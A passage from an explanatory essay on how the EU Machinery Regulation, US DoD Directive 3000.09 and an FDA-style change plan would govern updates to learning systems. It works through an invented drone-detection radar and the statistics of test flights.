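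The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether a frozen model counts. On the narrow reading, a saw camera whose parameters never change in use isn't self-evolving. The introductory text supports this reading because it excludes software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed automatic functions.

The wider reading relies on the reasons for having the category. The same introductory text refers to dependence on data, opacity and autonomy, and a frozen neural network is as opaque and as dependent on data as one that keeps learning. Nobody programmed its rules by hand either, and its behaviour evolved during training, before the manufacturer sold it.

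The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but the wider one fits the rule's purpose. If frozen models fall outside the category, the saw's manufacturer could certify its own neural network. It could perhaps avoid independent assessment by switching learning off and sending out a new frozen model every month, even though a bad monthly update is no safer for the person using the saw than bad learning.

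The Regulation also applies the concept of substantial modification to changes after sale, but defines it more narrowly than the AI Act does. The change must be unplanned, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that calls for certain kinds of additional protection, such as new guards that require changes to the safety control system. Suppose an unplanned update makes the saw camera worse at recognising gloved hands. If the manufacturer can restore the old model, the machine may not need a new guard, and it isn't obvious that the update would count as a substantial modification.

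Other provisions limit the learning more directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and prevent any modification to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including modifications the machine generates while learning. The control system must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years. Self-evolving systems must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for one year. An investigator could use these records to work out why a change caused harm, but the Regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to explain the change before making it.

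### Retesting weapon systems

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets rules on autonomy in weapons. It covers weapons that select their own targets, and it can also cover a system that identifies possible targets and presents them to a human operator. The invented radar might therefore be included if the military connected it to an anti-drone gun.

The directive requires further verification and testing after any change made since initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. Engineers run regression tests on the software, with automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states and changes in how the system moves between states. Any new or revised state needs additional testing. The 2023 version also requires retesting after changes that result from machine learning, to show that the system is still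 safe and still works as intended.

This is the clearest answer among these regimes because it doesn't exempt changes that the developer planned. However, the part about operating states suits conventional software better than a classifier. Version B of the radar has the same states as version A. Both track an object and then either raise an alarm or don't. A search for new states would find none, even though six small drones now get the opposite outcome. To detect that change, the tests would have to include small drones as targets.

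The directive is also harder to apply to systems that learn more often. If every parameter update counts as a change, a system that updates after every track would never finish testing. A programme office would probably have to freeze the model between tests, and so end up with the same position as the civil aviation authorities.

Some changes need review as well as tests. Senior officials review autonomous weapons, except those in certain exempt categories, before development and again before use. They may also need to review a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those they approved.

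For explanations, the directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status. The evidence about a change comes from testing.

### Version B under a change plan

No aviation authority offers a plan like the FDA's for a detector that learns, but the invented radar shows what such a plan would have to contain. Suppose the manufacturer had written one before version A went into service.

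| Part of the plan | Invented content for the radar |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retraining on new tracks from the same airfield, to reduce false alarms from birds and find more large drones |
| Data | Labels confirmed by camera or by a staged flight, never by a dismissed alarm alone |
| Retraining | Always from the approved version, on a separate computer |
| Performance tests | At most 1% false alarms, at least 95% of large drones detected, and fewer than 10 misses in 100 new staged flights by small drones |
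| Updates | Shadow running, release in stages, a briefing for operators and a way back to the old version |
| Impact assessment | A model that learns to ignore more birds may also ignore drones that resemble them |

Version B would pass on birds and large drones but not on small drones. All three results come from the same set of parameters, so the manufacturer can't install the two improvements without the loss on small drones, and the whole version fails.

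Version B would have failed earlier, at the data stage, because it learned from alarms that operators had dismissed. An engineer can do this check without drones, just by looking at where the labels came from.

A plan that set limits only on the overall rates would have allowed version B, and the manufacturer could have installed it without telling the authority. Under a pre-agreed plan, the authority makes its judgement before anyone has seen the new model, so any weakness in the test affects every later version.

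The impact assessment should lead the manufacturer to test small drones separately. Someone who asks which drones look most like birds will identify the small, slow ones without seeing any results from version B.

The number of flights also matters. With the 40 recorded small drones, the manufacturer could reject any version that misses five or more, which would exclude Version B, with its eight misses. This rule would have a 92% chance of rejecting a version that misses 20% of small drones, and about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting one that misses 5%. But a version that misses 15% would have a 26% chance of passing.

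The 100 new flights in the plan are a better test. They have about a 94% chance of stopping a version that misses 15% of small drones, and would almost always stop one that misses 20%. They have only a 3% chance of wrongly stopping a version that misses 5%. A version that passes with nine misses could still have a true miss rate as high as 15%, so passing wouldn't prove that the radar detects 95% of small drones. A manufacturer that needs firmer proof has to fly more drones.

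The version that the engineers retrained with corrected labels would be a good candidate for this plan, but it would have to be tested on the 100 new flights like any other version. At 20 flights a day, the test would take five days, a delay the manufacturer could accept for an update every few months.
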